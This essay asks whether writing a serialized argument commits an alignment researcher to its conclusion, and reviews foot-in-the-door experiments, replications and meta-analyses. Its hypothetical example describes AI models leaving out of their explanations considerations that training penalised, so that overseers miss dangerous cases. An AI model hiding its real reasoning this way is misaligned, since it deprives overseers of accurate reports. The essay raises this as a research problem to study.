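# Foot-in-the-door and escalating commitment as a model for serialized argument in alignment research

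## The question: can a series of posts commit its author step by step?

The foot-in-the-door effect is a finding in social psychology that people who first receive a small request agree to a larger one later more often than people who receive only the large one. The small one is called the initial request, and the larger one, whose acceptance the experimenter measures, is called the target request. Freedman and Fraser (1966) reported the best-known experiments in *Compliance without pressure*. A common explanation is that people who have done the small thing see themselves as the sort who do such things, and act accordingly the next time. If that is right, the effect may not require a request from someone else. Someone who takes a small public step unprompted, and then a larger one that builds on it, could become committed in much the same way.

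Researchers in AI alignment often take steps of that kind. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and much of it is posted on two linked websites, LessWrong and the more specialised AI Alignment Forum. When an argument is too long for one post, its author publishes an ordered set of posts called a "sequence". The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 with three of them. Could writing a sequence commit a researcher to its conclusion more firmly than the evidence warrants?

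### Why researchers argue in instalments

A serialized argument is a case that an author publishes in instalments, where later posts use the conclusions of earlier ones as premises. One example is Steven Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of 15 posts on how people could safely use an artificial general intelligence that learns and thinks on the same principles as the human brain. Post 1 covers definitions and motivation. In posts 2 to 7, which cover neuroscience, Byrnes argues that the brain combines large-scale learning algorithms with specific evolved reflexes. In posts 8 to 15, he applies that picture to safety. Anyone who rejects the neuroscience loses most of the reason to accept the safety posts, and in principle this would include Byrnes if he changed his mind.

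The dependence is even plainer in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, a 2025 sequence by Joar Skalse on reward learning, the methods by which an AI system infers from human data what it should aim for. The first of its seven questions is how to express goals to an AI system, and Skalse says the approach to every other question depends on the answer. Skalse thinks the usual answer, a reward function that gives outcomes numerical scores, is probably reasonable but worth re-examining now and then. The first four questions matter mainly as prerequisites for the fifth, which is whether a given learning method ends up with a good specification of the goal.

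Skalse's sequence is also a research agenda. The AI Alignment Forum's *Research Agendas* page uses that term for any account of the areas that people are working on or would like others to work on. When asking what commits one person, it is more useful to define a research agenda narrowly, as a researcher's stated problem, approach and planned work over years.

Authors usually write this way because their readers start far from the conclusion. LessWrong's *Inferential Distance* page defines "inferential distance" as the number of steps or concepts that two people need to share before one can get a point across to the other. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), which gives the example of a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist finds this a powerful argument, but someone without the scientific background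 hears a mildly interesting remark and concludes that the biologist is infatuated with a pet theory. Yudkowsky's remedy is to start from what the audience already accepts, which usually means going back further than feels necessary. An author whose conclusion lies ten steps from common ground therefore has to write many fairly uncontroversial posts first. Christiano (2018) followed this order in *Iterated Amplification*, starting with the problem, then giving the basic intuitions, and then presenting the proposed scheme.

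So the order that suits the reader also happens to run from small claims to large ones, just as the foot-in-the-door technique moves from a small initial request to a larger target request. This resemblance alone doesn't show that a series commits its author step by step, since geometry textbooks follow the same order.

There is also reason to doubt that most sequences commit their authors step by step. *Risks from Learned Optimization* was published as five posts, each corresponding to a section of a single paper, so Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues did not become committed to the argument between posts. Skalse's posts are largely overviews of finished papers, and the first lays out the whole agenda. Byrnes also says at the start where his series is heading. The foot-in-the-door model fits best when an author works out the argument while publishing it and does not yet know what the later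 posts will contain.

### The warning in "Cached Selves"

People on these sites have long worried about how their own words affect them. *Cached Selves* (2009), by Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk, is LessWrong's best-known statement of this worry. (In computing, a cache is a store of earlier results that a machine reuses instead of recomputing them.) In their account, the brain builds a self-image from memories of what the person has said and done. Someone who says X without obvious outside pressure is then liable to come to believe it, almost regardless of why they said it. A newly promoted manager who praises rule-following because she wants her staff to follow her rules may come to believe in rule-following generally.

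Salamon and Rayhawk based this on three pieces of research. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people to tell others that a tedious experiment had been interesting. Those paid $20 still thought the experiment was boring, while those paid $1 tended to report later that it had been interesting. There are two standard explanations. According to self-perception theory, the people paid $1 looked at their own behaviour and inferred that they must have liked the experiment, since a dollar seemed too little to explain what they had said. According to one version of cognitive dissonance theory, they disliked the thought of being someone who lies for a dollar, so they convinced themselves that what they had said was true.

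Jonathan Freedman later ran a similar experiment with boys aged seven to nine and a battery-operated robot. He told all of them that playing with it was wrong. Some heard a severe threat or had an adult watching, while others heard a mild threat and were unsupervised. Later, a researcher who seemed to have no connection with the first session left each boy alone with the robot and said he could play with it. Most of the boys from the severe or supervised groups did, but most of those who had heard the mild threat unsupervised left it alone. This interested Salamon and Rayhawk because behavior had changed as well as professed opinion, and in children who were presumably not reasoning much about it. Their third example was the 1966 foot-in-the-door work.

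They wrote that a person who works for a cause says things to draw in newcomers, befriend donors and get colleagues to collaborate, and that this person's beliefs will tend to drift towards "whatever my allies want to hear". An alignment researcher with a popular sequence has all three audiences.

In 2021 a note was added to the top of "Cached Selves." Its writer believed that a large majority of "the priming studies" had failed to replicate, but admitted to not having looked into it in depth. The writer still found many of the post's suggested countermeasures useful, but advised readers not to adopt them on the strength of the studies. Priming is the supposed effect of a passing stimulus, such as a word or an image, on what someone does next. "Cached Selves" is mostly about consistency effects, which Salamon and Rayhawk described as related to priming but distinct from it, because they come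 from one's own actions instead of one's perceptions and last longer. Failed replications of priming therefore don't automatically count against the consistency studies. But the note's advice makes no exception for those studies, and a reader in 2021 had good reason to be wary of social psychology from the 1950s and 1960s. It makes sense to check the replication record of the consistency experiments separately.

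Even if all of these studies hold up, their subjects were in a different position from someone writing a sequence. Festinger and Carlsmith's subjects said something they did not believe. A researcher who publishes post 1 normally believes it already, so consistency pressure (the pull to act and speak in line with what one has done and said before) could at most explain why the belief stays. The studies also involved a single earlier act or one brief episode, not a run of eight posts. And nobody knows whether this population is typical. Salamon and Rayhawk guessed, without data, that LessWrong readers might be less vulnerable than average to some of these effects, and pointed out that someone could test it. A commenter, also without data, guessed that more intelligent people might be more prone to them.

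### Eight posts and one objection

A hypothetical researcher notices something odd about how AI models explain their answers and publishes eight posts over a year.

1. When a model explains an answer, the explanation sometimes leaves out a consideration that in fact changed the answer.
2. The omissions follow a pattern: models mostly leave out the considerations that training penalised them for mentioning.
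3. The pattern deserves a name and a formal definition, which she supplies.
4. It will get worse as developers train models harder.
5. Overseers who rely on reading explanations will therefore miss the most dangerous cases.
6. A different training method would avoid the problem.
7. Here are the experiments that would show whether the method works, with replies to some objections.
8. Here is a five-year agenda, with open problems and an invitation to collaborators and funders.

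Post 1 makes a modest claim that nearly everyone agrees with, and post 8 sets out a career plan. A month after post 8, a reader shows that the examples behind post 2 were a skewed selection. In a fresh sample, the models leave out penalised and unpenalised considerations about equally often. Post 1 still holds, but posts 3 to 8 all depend on post 2.

To see how far her confidence should fall, suppose, again with invented figures, that the agenda needs all seven earlier posts to be right, and that each has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before it. The chance that the whole chain holds is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%. If the objection cuts post 2 from 90% to 30% and the other figures stay the same, the chance for the whole chain drops by two thirds, to about 16%. Even before the objection, the chain was slightly less likely than not to hold, which is easy to lose sight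 of when each post seems solid as it goes up.

She might still be right to carry on. She might show that the fresh sample has its own flaw, or find a route to post 3 that doesn't need post 2. She might also accept the 16% and judge the work worth doing anyway, because the payoff would be large and few others are trying. She has also spent a year becoming good at this, which matters when choosing what to work on next but isn't evidence that post 2 is true.

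Lock-in means staying with an agenda longer than the available evidence warrants *because of* earlier steps taken in it, so none of the above qualifies. A researcher who persists with good grounds is not locked in, and science needs a fair number of such people. One who persists too long because she misread an objection has made a mistake, but her earlier posts need not have caused it. The case is less clear if she stays because of a grant that the series won for her. The earlier steps are then part of the cause, though her self-image may have nothing to do with it.

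We could tell whether publishing had locked a researcher in by comparing her with a twin who has the same evidence and skills but never published any of it. If the twin would drop the agenda after the objection and the researcher does not, the difference is lock-in. The control group in a foot-in-the-door experiment provides this kind of comparison, but nobody can run it for a single researcher. Outsiders see only that she carried on. They also see a selected group, since people who write eight posts were probably more confident than most to begin with.

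### The five links

The claim that serial publication produces lock-in consists of five smaller claims. No known experiment has followed a researcher through a series of posts, so the evidence for each claim has to come from other people in other situations. That evidence may be good for one claim and absent for the next.

1. *A small step raises acceptance of the next.* Having published post 1, the researcher is readier to assert post 2 than she would have been had she left post 1 in a drawer. This is the link nearest to what the foot-in-the-door experiments measured. In those, however, somebody else chose the next step and asked for it.

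2. *The effect builds over many steps.* The classic design has two requests and her series has eight posts. If the pull fades after the first step, or stays the same size however many steps follow, then a long series is no more binding than a short one and the staircase picture is wrong.

3. *Public and effortful steps bind more.* The psychologist Robert Cialdini has made this a central part of his account of commitment. It is also what would make a forum post riskier than a page in a private notebook. Publishing has an opposite effect to set against it, since readers can attack post 2 before post 3 exists. In the example they were slow.

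4. *The author's belief moves, as well as the behaviour.* She could go on writing instalments and applying for grants while privately thinking that the objection was right. That would still be lock-in, but of her conduct only, and a friend could perhaps talk her out of it over dinner. If her beliefs have moved too, she will sincerely find the objection weak.

5. *The result outlasts contrary evidence.* The homeowners of 1966 faced a further request, and no one gave them a reason to think that their first agreement had been a mistake. The researcher has been given exactly such a reason. If her commitment gives way once a good objection arrives, the first four links could all be sound and serial publication would still do little lasting damage.

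## The foot-in-the-door effect and its size

The step from one small act to the next has by far the most evidence of the five links. Nearly all of that evidence builds on two experiments that Freedman and Fraser ran in Palo Alto, California. The effect they found is probably real, but later researchers have estimated it at a fraction of the original size and have found it reliably only for a fairly narrow kind of request.

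### A survey about soap

In the first experiment, callers telephoned women chosen at random from the directory and said they were from the "California Consumers' Group". They asked one group to answer a few questions about household soaps, and those who agreed answered on the spot. They made the same request to a second group, but told those who agreed that they were only lining up respondents and would ring again if needed. To a third group, they described the organisation and its survey without making a request.

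Three days later the women got a second call with the target request, which was to let five or six men into the house for two hours to count and classify their household products. A control group got this request without any earlier call. Each group had 36 women.

| Earlier call | Agreed to the inventory |
|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 19 of 36 (52.8%) |
| Agreed to a survey but never took it | 12 of 36 (33.3%) |
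| Heard about the organisation only | 10 of 36 (27.8%) |
| None | 8 of 36 (22.2%) |

Women who had answered the questions agreed more than twice as often as the controls. Just hearing about the organisation made almost no difference, so familiarity with the caller can't explain much of the increase.

The result for the women who agreed to a survey but never took it is harder to interpret. They had said yes to a small request, which the technique's name suggests is what matters, but only four more of them than of the controls agreed to the larger one. Chance could easily produce that gap. It could also, though less easily, produce the gap of seven between them and the women who answered the survey. The experiment therefore leaves open whether agreeing to the small request is enough or whether a person has to carry it out. A researcher who announces a sequence and never writes it is roughly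 like the women who agreed and heard no more about the survey.

About a third of the women who heard the soap request turned it down, and none of them went on to accept the inventory. Freedman and Fraser kept them in the analysis, although the theory is about people who say yes. A woman who answers a stranger's questions about soap is probably more obliging to begin with than one who declines, so leaving out the refusers would confuse that difference with an effect of the survey.

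Excluding the women who refused the small request could create a false effect. Suppose the soap request had no effect, and 8 of every 36 women would have accepted the inventory regardless. Suppose too that all 8 were among the 24 or so who accept small requests. An experimenter who excluded the refusers would then find that 8 of 24 agreed, or 33%, against 22% of controls. The control group also contains women who would have refused the soap survey, but the experimenter can't identify them because nobody asked them. The fair comparison is therefore between everyone who heard the small request and everyone who didn't.

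*The safe-driving sign study*, a post on the psychology blog of the textbook publisher Macmillan Learning, points out that the published percentages include women who refused the small request, and so understate how often women complied after agreeing to it. All 19 acceptances in the survey group came from the two thirds who took the survey, so about 19 in 24 of those women, or 79%, accepted. If would-be refusers in the control group also turned down the inventory, the matching control figure is about 8 in 24, or 33%. The small step may therefore have raised compliance among the women who took it by about 46 percentage points, compared with the 31-point difference between the group averages. This matters for the analogy because a researcher who has published post 1 has already taken the small step. But the 46-point estimate depends on the assumption about the control group, and the experimenters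 never identified which of those women would have refused the survey.

### The sign on the lawn

In the second and best-known experiment, experimenters went to every third or fourth house along residential blocks and made one of four small requests. They asked some residents to put a sign in a window of their home or car, either a three-inch-square one about safe driving or a similar one reading "Keep California Beautiful". They asked others to sign a petition to California's senators, for legislation either to promote safe driving or to keep the state beautiful. Two weeks later, different experimenters made the target request. They asked the residents to put up a badly lettered safe-driving sign, so large that it would hide most of the front of the house, in the front garden for seven to ten days. These experimenters didn't know which small request each resident had received, and gave no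 sign of any connection with the earlier visitors.

| Small first request | Accepted the large sign |
|---|---|
| Small safe-driving sign | 19 of 25 (76.0%) |
| Safe-driving petition | 11 of 23 (47.8%) |
| Small "Keep California Beautiful" sign | 10 of 21 (47.6%) |
| "Keep California Beautiful" petition | 9 of 19 (47.4%) |
| None | 4 of 24 (16.7%) |

The beauty petition result is at least as surprising as the result for the matched requests. Residents were asked to sign a petition about scenery, and two weeks later a stranger asked them to put up a sign about traffic that would block their windows. Nearly half agreed, compared with one in six of the people who had no earlier visit. Neither loyalty to a cause nor politeness towards a particular person explains that very well. Agreement rose to 76% when the cause and the kind of act both matched. A series of posts resembles the matched case,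 since each instalment is the same sort of act on the same subject as the last.

But 25 people is a small group. The odds of a yes were 19 to 6 among people who heard the small safe-driving request and 4 to 20 among the controls. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 16, with a conventional 95% interval of roughly 4 to 65. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because Freedman and Fraser randomised by block and not by household. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, and they talk, so five people on one street provide less information than five people on five streets.

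Experiments with groups this small also tend to overestimate the effects they detect, because only large differences reach significance. With 4 of the 24 controls agreeing, at least 11 of the 25 people in the matched group, or 44%, had to agree for the difference to pass the usual significance test, so a moderate effect would have been missed. The observed 76% is far above that threshold, but the small groups are still a reason to expect lower figures from later studies.

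Freedman and Fraser reported only that acceptance of the small request did not differ much between the four groups. They did not say how many people agreed to the small sign, though according to Macmillan Learning, some secondary accounts say nearly everyone did. As in the soap experiment, Freedman and Fraser's percentages include everyone who heard a small request, whether or not they agreed to it.

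JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, gets the comparison wrong. It says that people who agreed to the small request were later more likely to accept the large sign than those who refused the small one. (It also puts the small sign in the yard instead of the window.) Comparing these two groups would show a difference even if the first request had no effect, because obliging people say yes to both. In the soap experiment, the rates of agreement to the large request would have been 79% and zero. Comparing researchers who publish a first post with those who never start would be the same mistake.

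The Macmillan post raises a more interesting objection, that the sign experiment may not show a foot-in-the-door effect at all. If nobody knows how many people accepted the small sign, perhaps the request itself raised agreement, whether or not people accepted it. Someone who refused a three-inch sign might have felt mean and agreed to the second request two weeks later to make up for it. The soap experiment counts against this, since nobody who refused the first request there agreed to the second. If the same was true in the sign experiment, at least 76% of the matched group must have accepted the small sign. That figure is plausible, but it is an inference from a different experiment.

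Freedman and Fraser were careful about how far their results reached. The people making requests appeared to represent non-profit organisations, and the causes in the sign experiment, safe driving and keeping California beautiful, were uncontroversial. Residents who accepted the big sign had to put up with a blocked view, but they did not have to change their minds about anything. A researcher moving from a modest claim to a disputed one has to assert something that informed colleagues may reject, which no participant in either experiment had to do.

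### Poland and Ukraine, forty and fifty years on

Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated the household-inventory experiment as closely as they could in Poland and Ukraine, in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013 it had no significant effect in either country, and fewer people agreed to the requests than in 2003. They add that nobody has since obtained an effect as large as the original.

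Only one of the four attempts produced a significant result, which is a poor record for such a well-known finding. But this is weaker evidence against the effect than it seems, because people are less likely to agree to the target request now. According to the Macmillan post, a woman today would be very unlikely to let five or six strange men into her home for two hours because of a phone call. When almost everyone refuses, it is hard for an experiment to detect an increase in agreement. If only 2% of controls would accept the inventory and the small request doubled the odds, agreement would rise to about 4%, and an experimenter would need some 1,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

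Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski explain their results by the procedure's high ecological validity, meaning its closeness to ordinary life. Presumably, people's answers to a real request about their home depend on how people in that place and decade feel about strangers. That's reasonable, but it can excuse too many of the technique's failures. If the technique works only under the right social conditions, then its success in one setting is a poor guide to another, and an online forum of AI researchers is very different from both Palo Alto in 1966 and Ukraine in 2003.

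The 2003 results from the two countries may also differ less than they appear to, because two effects of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for statistical significance. The repeat experiments show that the original procedure no longer works reliably, but the wider literature is needed to judge whether a better-chosen request would still produce the effect.

### What the averages show

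A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. General meta-analyses of the foot-in-the-door technique by Beaman and colleagues (1983), Fern and colleagues (1986), Burger (1999), and Pascual and Guéguen (2005) all found that a small first request makes people more likely, on average, to agree to a later one. The evidence for the direction of the effect therefore doesn't depend on the original 1966 experiments alone.

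Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, concluded that the foot-in-the-door effect was small even under optimal conditions, with a correlation of r = .17 between receiving the small request and accepting the large one. If half of all the people in an experiment accepted the large request, a correlation of that size would mean about 58% acceptance among those who had received the small request first and 42% among the rest. The optimal conditions included a prosocial topic, meaning that the request was for help or for support of a good cause.

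They also looked at the opposite technique, door-in-the-face, in which people refuse a very large first request and then receive a smaller one. Its effect was about the same size, at r = .15. Door-in-the-face worked only when the second request came soon after the first, while the length of the delay made no difference to foot-in-the-door. This is relevant to a series of posts published weeks or months apart, though the delays in such experiments were much shorter than the years a research agenda can take. The foot-in-the-door effect did depend on whether people received an incentive for the first request, which bears on why the effect occurs.

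The most recent large review, *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), covers more than the foot-in-the-door effect. It examines how a first good deed affects the next choice. A good deed sometimes leads to more good behaviour and sometimes seems to lead to moral licensing, in which people who have done something good become less likely to do the next good thing or more likely to do something bad. The review covers 217 effects from 161 studies of people who had done, recalled or imagined something good, with 31,242 participants in all. Of these effects, 37 came from foot-in-the-door experiments with prosocial requests, such as asking people to wear a button for a good cause.

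For those 37 effects, Ferguson and colleagues report an average of g = −0.44, with a 95% interval from −0.59 to −0.29. The average is negative because they scored moral licensing as positive and consistency as negative. The small request therefore moved people towards agreement by 0.44 of a standard deviation, which is the usual direction for a foot-in-the-door effect. They place an effect of this size at around the 55th to 60th percentile of published effects in social psychology.

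This agrees fairly well with the older estimate, a correlation of .17, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations and lies inside the newer interval. Overlap between the two sets of studies doesn't fully explain the agreement, because at least half of the 37 effects date from 2006 or later, two decades after Dillard and colleagues published their estimate. The newer review also found no trend towards smaller effects over time within the foot-in-the-door studies, which makes it less likely that the failures in Poland and Ukraine reflect a general weakening of the effect.

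The effect averages 0.44, but Ferguson and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the true effects follow a bell curve, roughly one design in ten would make people less likely to agree. If we know only that a situation has the foot-in-the-door structure, we would expect a push towards agreement, but its absence wouldn't be very surprising.

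Other experiments in the same review are harder to reconcile with a general human tendency to stay consistent. In 109 cases outside the foot-in-the-door tradition, researchers led people to do, recall or imagine something good, then measured whether they would do another good thing. The average effect was 0.03, which is effectively zero, so acting well or thinking about it did not by itself lead people to do more good.

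Ferguson and colleagues suggest some possible reasons why foot-in-the-door studies get such different results from the other studies, though they could not test them. Both requests in a foot-in-the-door experiment ask for help, whereas the other studies might pair an imagined spell of volunteering with a choice about money. The second request is also larger than the first by design, which need not be true in the other studies. A series of research posts also escalates, and each step is the same kind of act as the last, but nobody is asking for help. The analogy with research is reasonably well supported if escalation or repetition produces the effect, but loses most of its support if the appeal for help does. Nobody has yet separated these explanations.

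The difference may also lie partly in how studies were labelled. The review counted a study as foot-in-the-door if its researchers called it that. Before 2001, when moral licensing became a recognised topic, a researcher whose small request had backfired might have seen the result as an anomaly and not published it. Afterwards, the same result could be published as moral licensing. Ferguson and colleagues raise this possibility, which would inflate the average foot-in-the-door effect.

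The review also doesn't cover delays like those between the posts of a serialized argument. It included only studies that measured both acts in the same session, on the grounds that other events might otherwise intervene and affect the result. This excludes both of the 1966 experiments, which had delays of three days and two weeks. One benefit is that their famous numbers can't be inflating the average. But a researcher reads criticism, runs experiments and talks to colleagues between posts, so the effect of intervening events is much of what we would want to know. The 1984 finding is still the best evidence on delays among these reviews.

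### How many failures are missing?

Researchers tend to publish experiments that work and abandon those that don't, so a literature can overstate an effect even if every study in it is reported honestly. Ferguson and colleagues asked for unpublished results, and those they received made up about a quarter of the effects in their analysis, but none came from foot-in-the-door studies. Much of that work is decades old, and records of abandoned experiments from the 1970s are hard to find.

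They therefore had to look for indirect signs of missing studies, and the signs were mixed. In one check, they plotted each result against its precision to see whether imprecise, non-significant results were missing. The foot-in-the-door studies fell on both sides of the significance line, which is reassuring. With the median sample of 74 people and a true effect of 0.44, a study would reach significance less than half the time, so a literature made up entirely of significant results would be suspicious.

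Another check fits a line to test whether smaller studies report larger effects, as they would if small studies were published only when they happened to find large ones. It found no such pattern, but it had little chance of detecting one, so the result is uninformative. The slope is so uncertain that, at one extreme, bias would account for nearly all of the 0.44 in a study of typical size, while at the other the true effect would be considerably larger than the average.

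A selection model, which estimates how much more likely some results are to be reported than others, fit the data better when it allowed for missing studies. Oddly, correcting for them raised the estimated effect slightly, to 0.47. Ferguson and colleagues still conclude that they can't rule out an overestimate, and they advise treating their averages as upper limits when planning new studies. It seems right to treat 0.44 the same way. The true effect could be zero only if a great many failed studies were missing, but 0.3 or even 0.2 is plausible.

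### From effect sizes to people

The effect of a small request is easier to understand as a change in the percentage of people who say yes than as r or g. Suppose 20% of people accept the large request without a smaller one first, which is close to the rate in the 1966 control groups. The usual conversion treats each yes or no as the result of an underlying willingness that varies continuously from person to person.

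1. Turn r into a difference in standard deviations by dividing 2r by the square root of (1 − r²). For r = .17 this gives 0.345. The figure of 0.44 is already in the right form.
2. Multiply by π/√3, or about 1.81, to get the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. The results are 0.63 and 0.80, which correspond to odds ratios of about 1.9 and 2.2.
3. Multiply the starting odds by the odds ratio. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and these rise to about 0.47 and 0.56.
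4. Turn the odds back into percentages, by dividing each by one plus itself. The answers are about 32% and 36%.

The estimated gain depends slightly on how r is converted. If r is the correlation between being in the small-request group and saying yes, and the two groups are equal in size, an r of .17 corresponds to a rise in agreement from 20% to about 35%. With either conversion, the reviews imply a gain of 12 to 16 percentage points. The 1966 results are much larger on the same scale.

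| Source of the estimate | Odds ratio | Agreement, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Dillard and colleagues, best case | 1.9 | 32% |
| Ferguson and colleagues, prosocial requests | 2.2 | 36% |
| Soap survey answered, 1966 | 3.9 | 49% |
| Petition or beauty sign, 1966 (three groups together) | 4.5 | 53% |
| Small safe-driving sign, 1966 | 16 | 80% |

Most people who have heard of the foot-in-the-door effect have the bottom row in mind, but the top two rows are a better guide to what a small request usually does. Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the interval around the sign result starts at about 4, well above 2.2. The close match between the two signs may have contributed, as may whatever made Palo Alto residents in 1966 so willing to agree. One unusually strong result in a favourable setting is compatible with a modest effect in general.

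A gain of 16 points would mean that, out of a hundred people, 16 agree because of the small request, 20 would have agreed anyway, and 64 still refuse. That gain would be very useful to a charity, but it is a rather weak explanation of how people become trapped, since most of those who took the small step can still decline the large one.

How much the same push would affect a researcher depends on how likely she already was to take the next step. Applying the odds ratio of 2.2 to her is pure analogy, but it gives a sense of scale. If there was a 90% chance that she would assert post 2 without having published post 1, publishing post 1 would raise it to about 95%. The change is small because she believed the argument and had already planned to continue. The push would matter most if she were close to undecided. A 40% chance of continuing would become about 60%, so she would probably continue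 instead of retreating. Researchers are seldom that undecided about their second post, but they might well be after a serious objection to it.

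## Why a small first step works, and when it fails

Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, attributed the wide variation in foot-in-the-door results to six psychological processes that a small request can set off at the same time. Some make people more likely to agree to a second request and others make them less likely, so the outcome depends on which ones a particular procedure triggers.

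| Process | What changes in the person | What should strengthen it | What should cancel or reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-perception | Infers "I'm someone who does this sort of thing" | Doing the favour, beyond just agreeing to it | Refusing the first request |
| Attribution | Settles on a reason for having said yes | A label such as "helpful" | Payment, or an excuse nobody could refuse |
| Consistency | Feels that a no would clash with the earlier yes | Caring a lot about being consistent | Caring little about it |
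| Commitment | Has put something into the cause and would lose it by leaving | A first step that took effort | A first step that cost nothing |
| Reactance | Feels pushed, and resists | The same requester returning at once | A pause, or a new requester |
| Conformity | Learns what other people do | News that most people agree | News that most people refuse |

Because so many processes are involved and they have different effects, researchers can explain almost any result after the fact. The account is useful only where they can predict which condition should strengthen or cancel the effect, and then test the prediction. Experimenters have done this for a handful of conditions, most clearly for payment.

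### What people think made them say yes

Psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory (1967, 1972) implies that paying people for the first favour should weaken the effect, because the money explains why they said yes. Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, describes a test by Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir (1979). They telephoned people at random and asked them to spend five minutes discussing pedestrian safety, offering half of them $1.50. Two days later, a different caller asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Of the people who had talked for nothing, 64.3% agreed, compared with 33.3% of the paid group and 45% of a control group who got only the second call.

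Self-perception explains why payment would remove the gain. It doesn't so easily explain why the paid group came out below the controls, since people who learn nothing about themselves from a paid chat should behave like people who never had one. Perhaps $1.50 for five minutes set a price that made 25 unpaid minutes look like a bad deal, though the shortfall could also be chance.

Seymour Uranowitz (1975) got a similar result without paying anyone. A man asked women in supermarkets to watch his shopping bag for a few minutes, telling some that he had lost a dollar bill and others that he had lost his wallet. After he returned and thanked them, another experimenter dropped a parcel from a bag nearby. Of the women who had helped the man with the lost dollar, 80% pointed out the parcel, compared with 45% of those who had helped the man with the lost wallet and 35% of women who had watched no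 bag. Both groups of helpers had done the same favour, but almost anyone would watch a bag for a man who has lost his wallet, so doing it reveals little about the helper.

Uranowitz's experiment is also closer than most to a researcher's situation, because only the first step was a request. Any woman who spoke up about the parcel did so on her own initiative.

Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, tried to raise or lower how altruistic people thought they were. They paid some participants $1 to sign a petition about homelessness, and told others that they were helpful people. Two days later, participants were asked to work on a canned food drive. Those who had been paid to sign saw themselves as less altruistic than those who had signed for nothing, and agreed less often. Being called helpful had the opposite effects.

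If this carries over to research, which nobody has tested, the effect may be stronger for unpaid writers than for paid ones. A researcher whose employer pays her to write a series can tell herself that it's her job. Someone who writes one unpaid in the evenings lacks that explanation, and may conclude that she must believe in it. Readers can also label her as the person who works on a particular problem.

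### Agreeing, trying and doing

If people judge their character by what they do, carrying out a favour should affect their later compliance more than promising it. The 1966 soap experiment found only weak, inconclusive evidence for this. Dillard (1990), in *Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique*, tested it in the field by varying the size of the first request and whether people carried it out or only agreed to it. The first request was to address envelopes for an environmental organisation. The target request, made one to three weeks later, was to work for several hours on a hiking trail. Dillard concluded that people may well infer something about themselves from the first favour, but that a strict self-perception account doesn't hold up.

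Reviews of the literature also disagree about whether more effortful first steps produce a larger effect. Self-perception theory implies that they should, but Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon looked for this link and didn't find it. According to Ferguson and colleagues, Burger's later review found that larger initial requests work better than smaller ones. Relying on either result would be unwise.

A small first request may work even when people can't fulfil it. In a Polish experiment that Dolinski published in 2000, a young man asked passers-by the way to a street that didn't exist in their city. They typically thought for a moment and said they didn't know. About 100 metres further on, a young woman asked them to watch her heavy bag for a few minutes while she visited a friend on the fifth floor. Of those who had met the man, 58% agreed, compared with 34% of those who hadn't. Answering the man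 took only a few seconds and didn't help him, so the first act can't need to be demanding or successful. But some may have agreed because they felt bad about failing him, which would be a different effect.

A second request can also come too soon. *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* (Guadagno, Asher and colleagues, 2001) cites earlier work in which too short a delay between requests produced resistance and significantly reduced the effect. This fits reactance, the urge to resist when one feels pushed. Someone who has just done a favour may well suspect a trick if the same person immediately asks for a bigger one.

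But an immediate second request doesn't always fail. Peter Reingen (1978) raised more money for a heart charity by first asking students a few survey questions in the same conversation. In their meta-analysis, Fern and colleagues found that the technique works whether the same person or someone else makes the second request. These averages could still hide a problem when the same person asks again immediately.

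A researcher who sets her own pace has no pushy requester to resist. But if critics press her to abandon post 2, reactance could make her more committed to the agenda. The harder they press, the more she may want to defend the post.

### Does a new self-image cause the second yes?

Payment and labels change both how people see themselves and what they agree to, but this doesn't prove that the change in self-image causes the change in what they agree to. Psychologists have tried several ways to find out whether it does.

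Eisenberg, Cialdini and colleagues (1987) tested whether the effect depends on reasoning from "I helped before" to "I'm the kind of person who helps". Earlier work suggested that children under about seven can't yet reason this way, so if the effect depends on it, the youngest children shouldn't show it. The experimenters gave children six coupons to exchange for toys and asked them to give one back for poor children who had none. A day or two later, the children could either play with fun toys or sort coloured paper for sick children in hospital. The earlier donation made no difference among five- and six-year-olds. Its effect approached statistical significance among seven- and eight-year-olds and was clear among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

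We would expect this if self-perception is responsible, but other things also change between the ages of five and eleven. Older children may remember the donation better, for example. Dolinski also doubts that very young children would change their general view of helping after one small incident. If they don't, the result fits theories that don't involve self-image.

One such theory is Robert Rittle's. In 1981 he arranged for people on their way into a laboratory session to come across a child struggling with a vending machine. Nearly all of them helped. On a later questionnaire, they rated their own altruism about the same as a control group did, but were less inclined to think that someone who helps a stranger could run into problems. Critics object that this wasn't a normal foot-in-the-door procedure, because most of them helped without being asked. But researchers usually take the first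 step unprompted too. A researcher might learn from post 1 that publishing is pleasant and that nobody attacks her for it. That would make her more willing to publish post 2 without making her any more attached to the argument.

The most direct approach is to measure self-image between the two requests. The people who helped Dillard with envelopes reported more positive attitudes to protecting the environment, but he measured attitudes in some people and willingness to work on the trail in others, so he couldn't tell whether those whose attitudes had changed were the ones who agreed to work on the trail.

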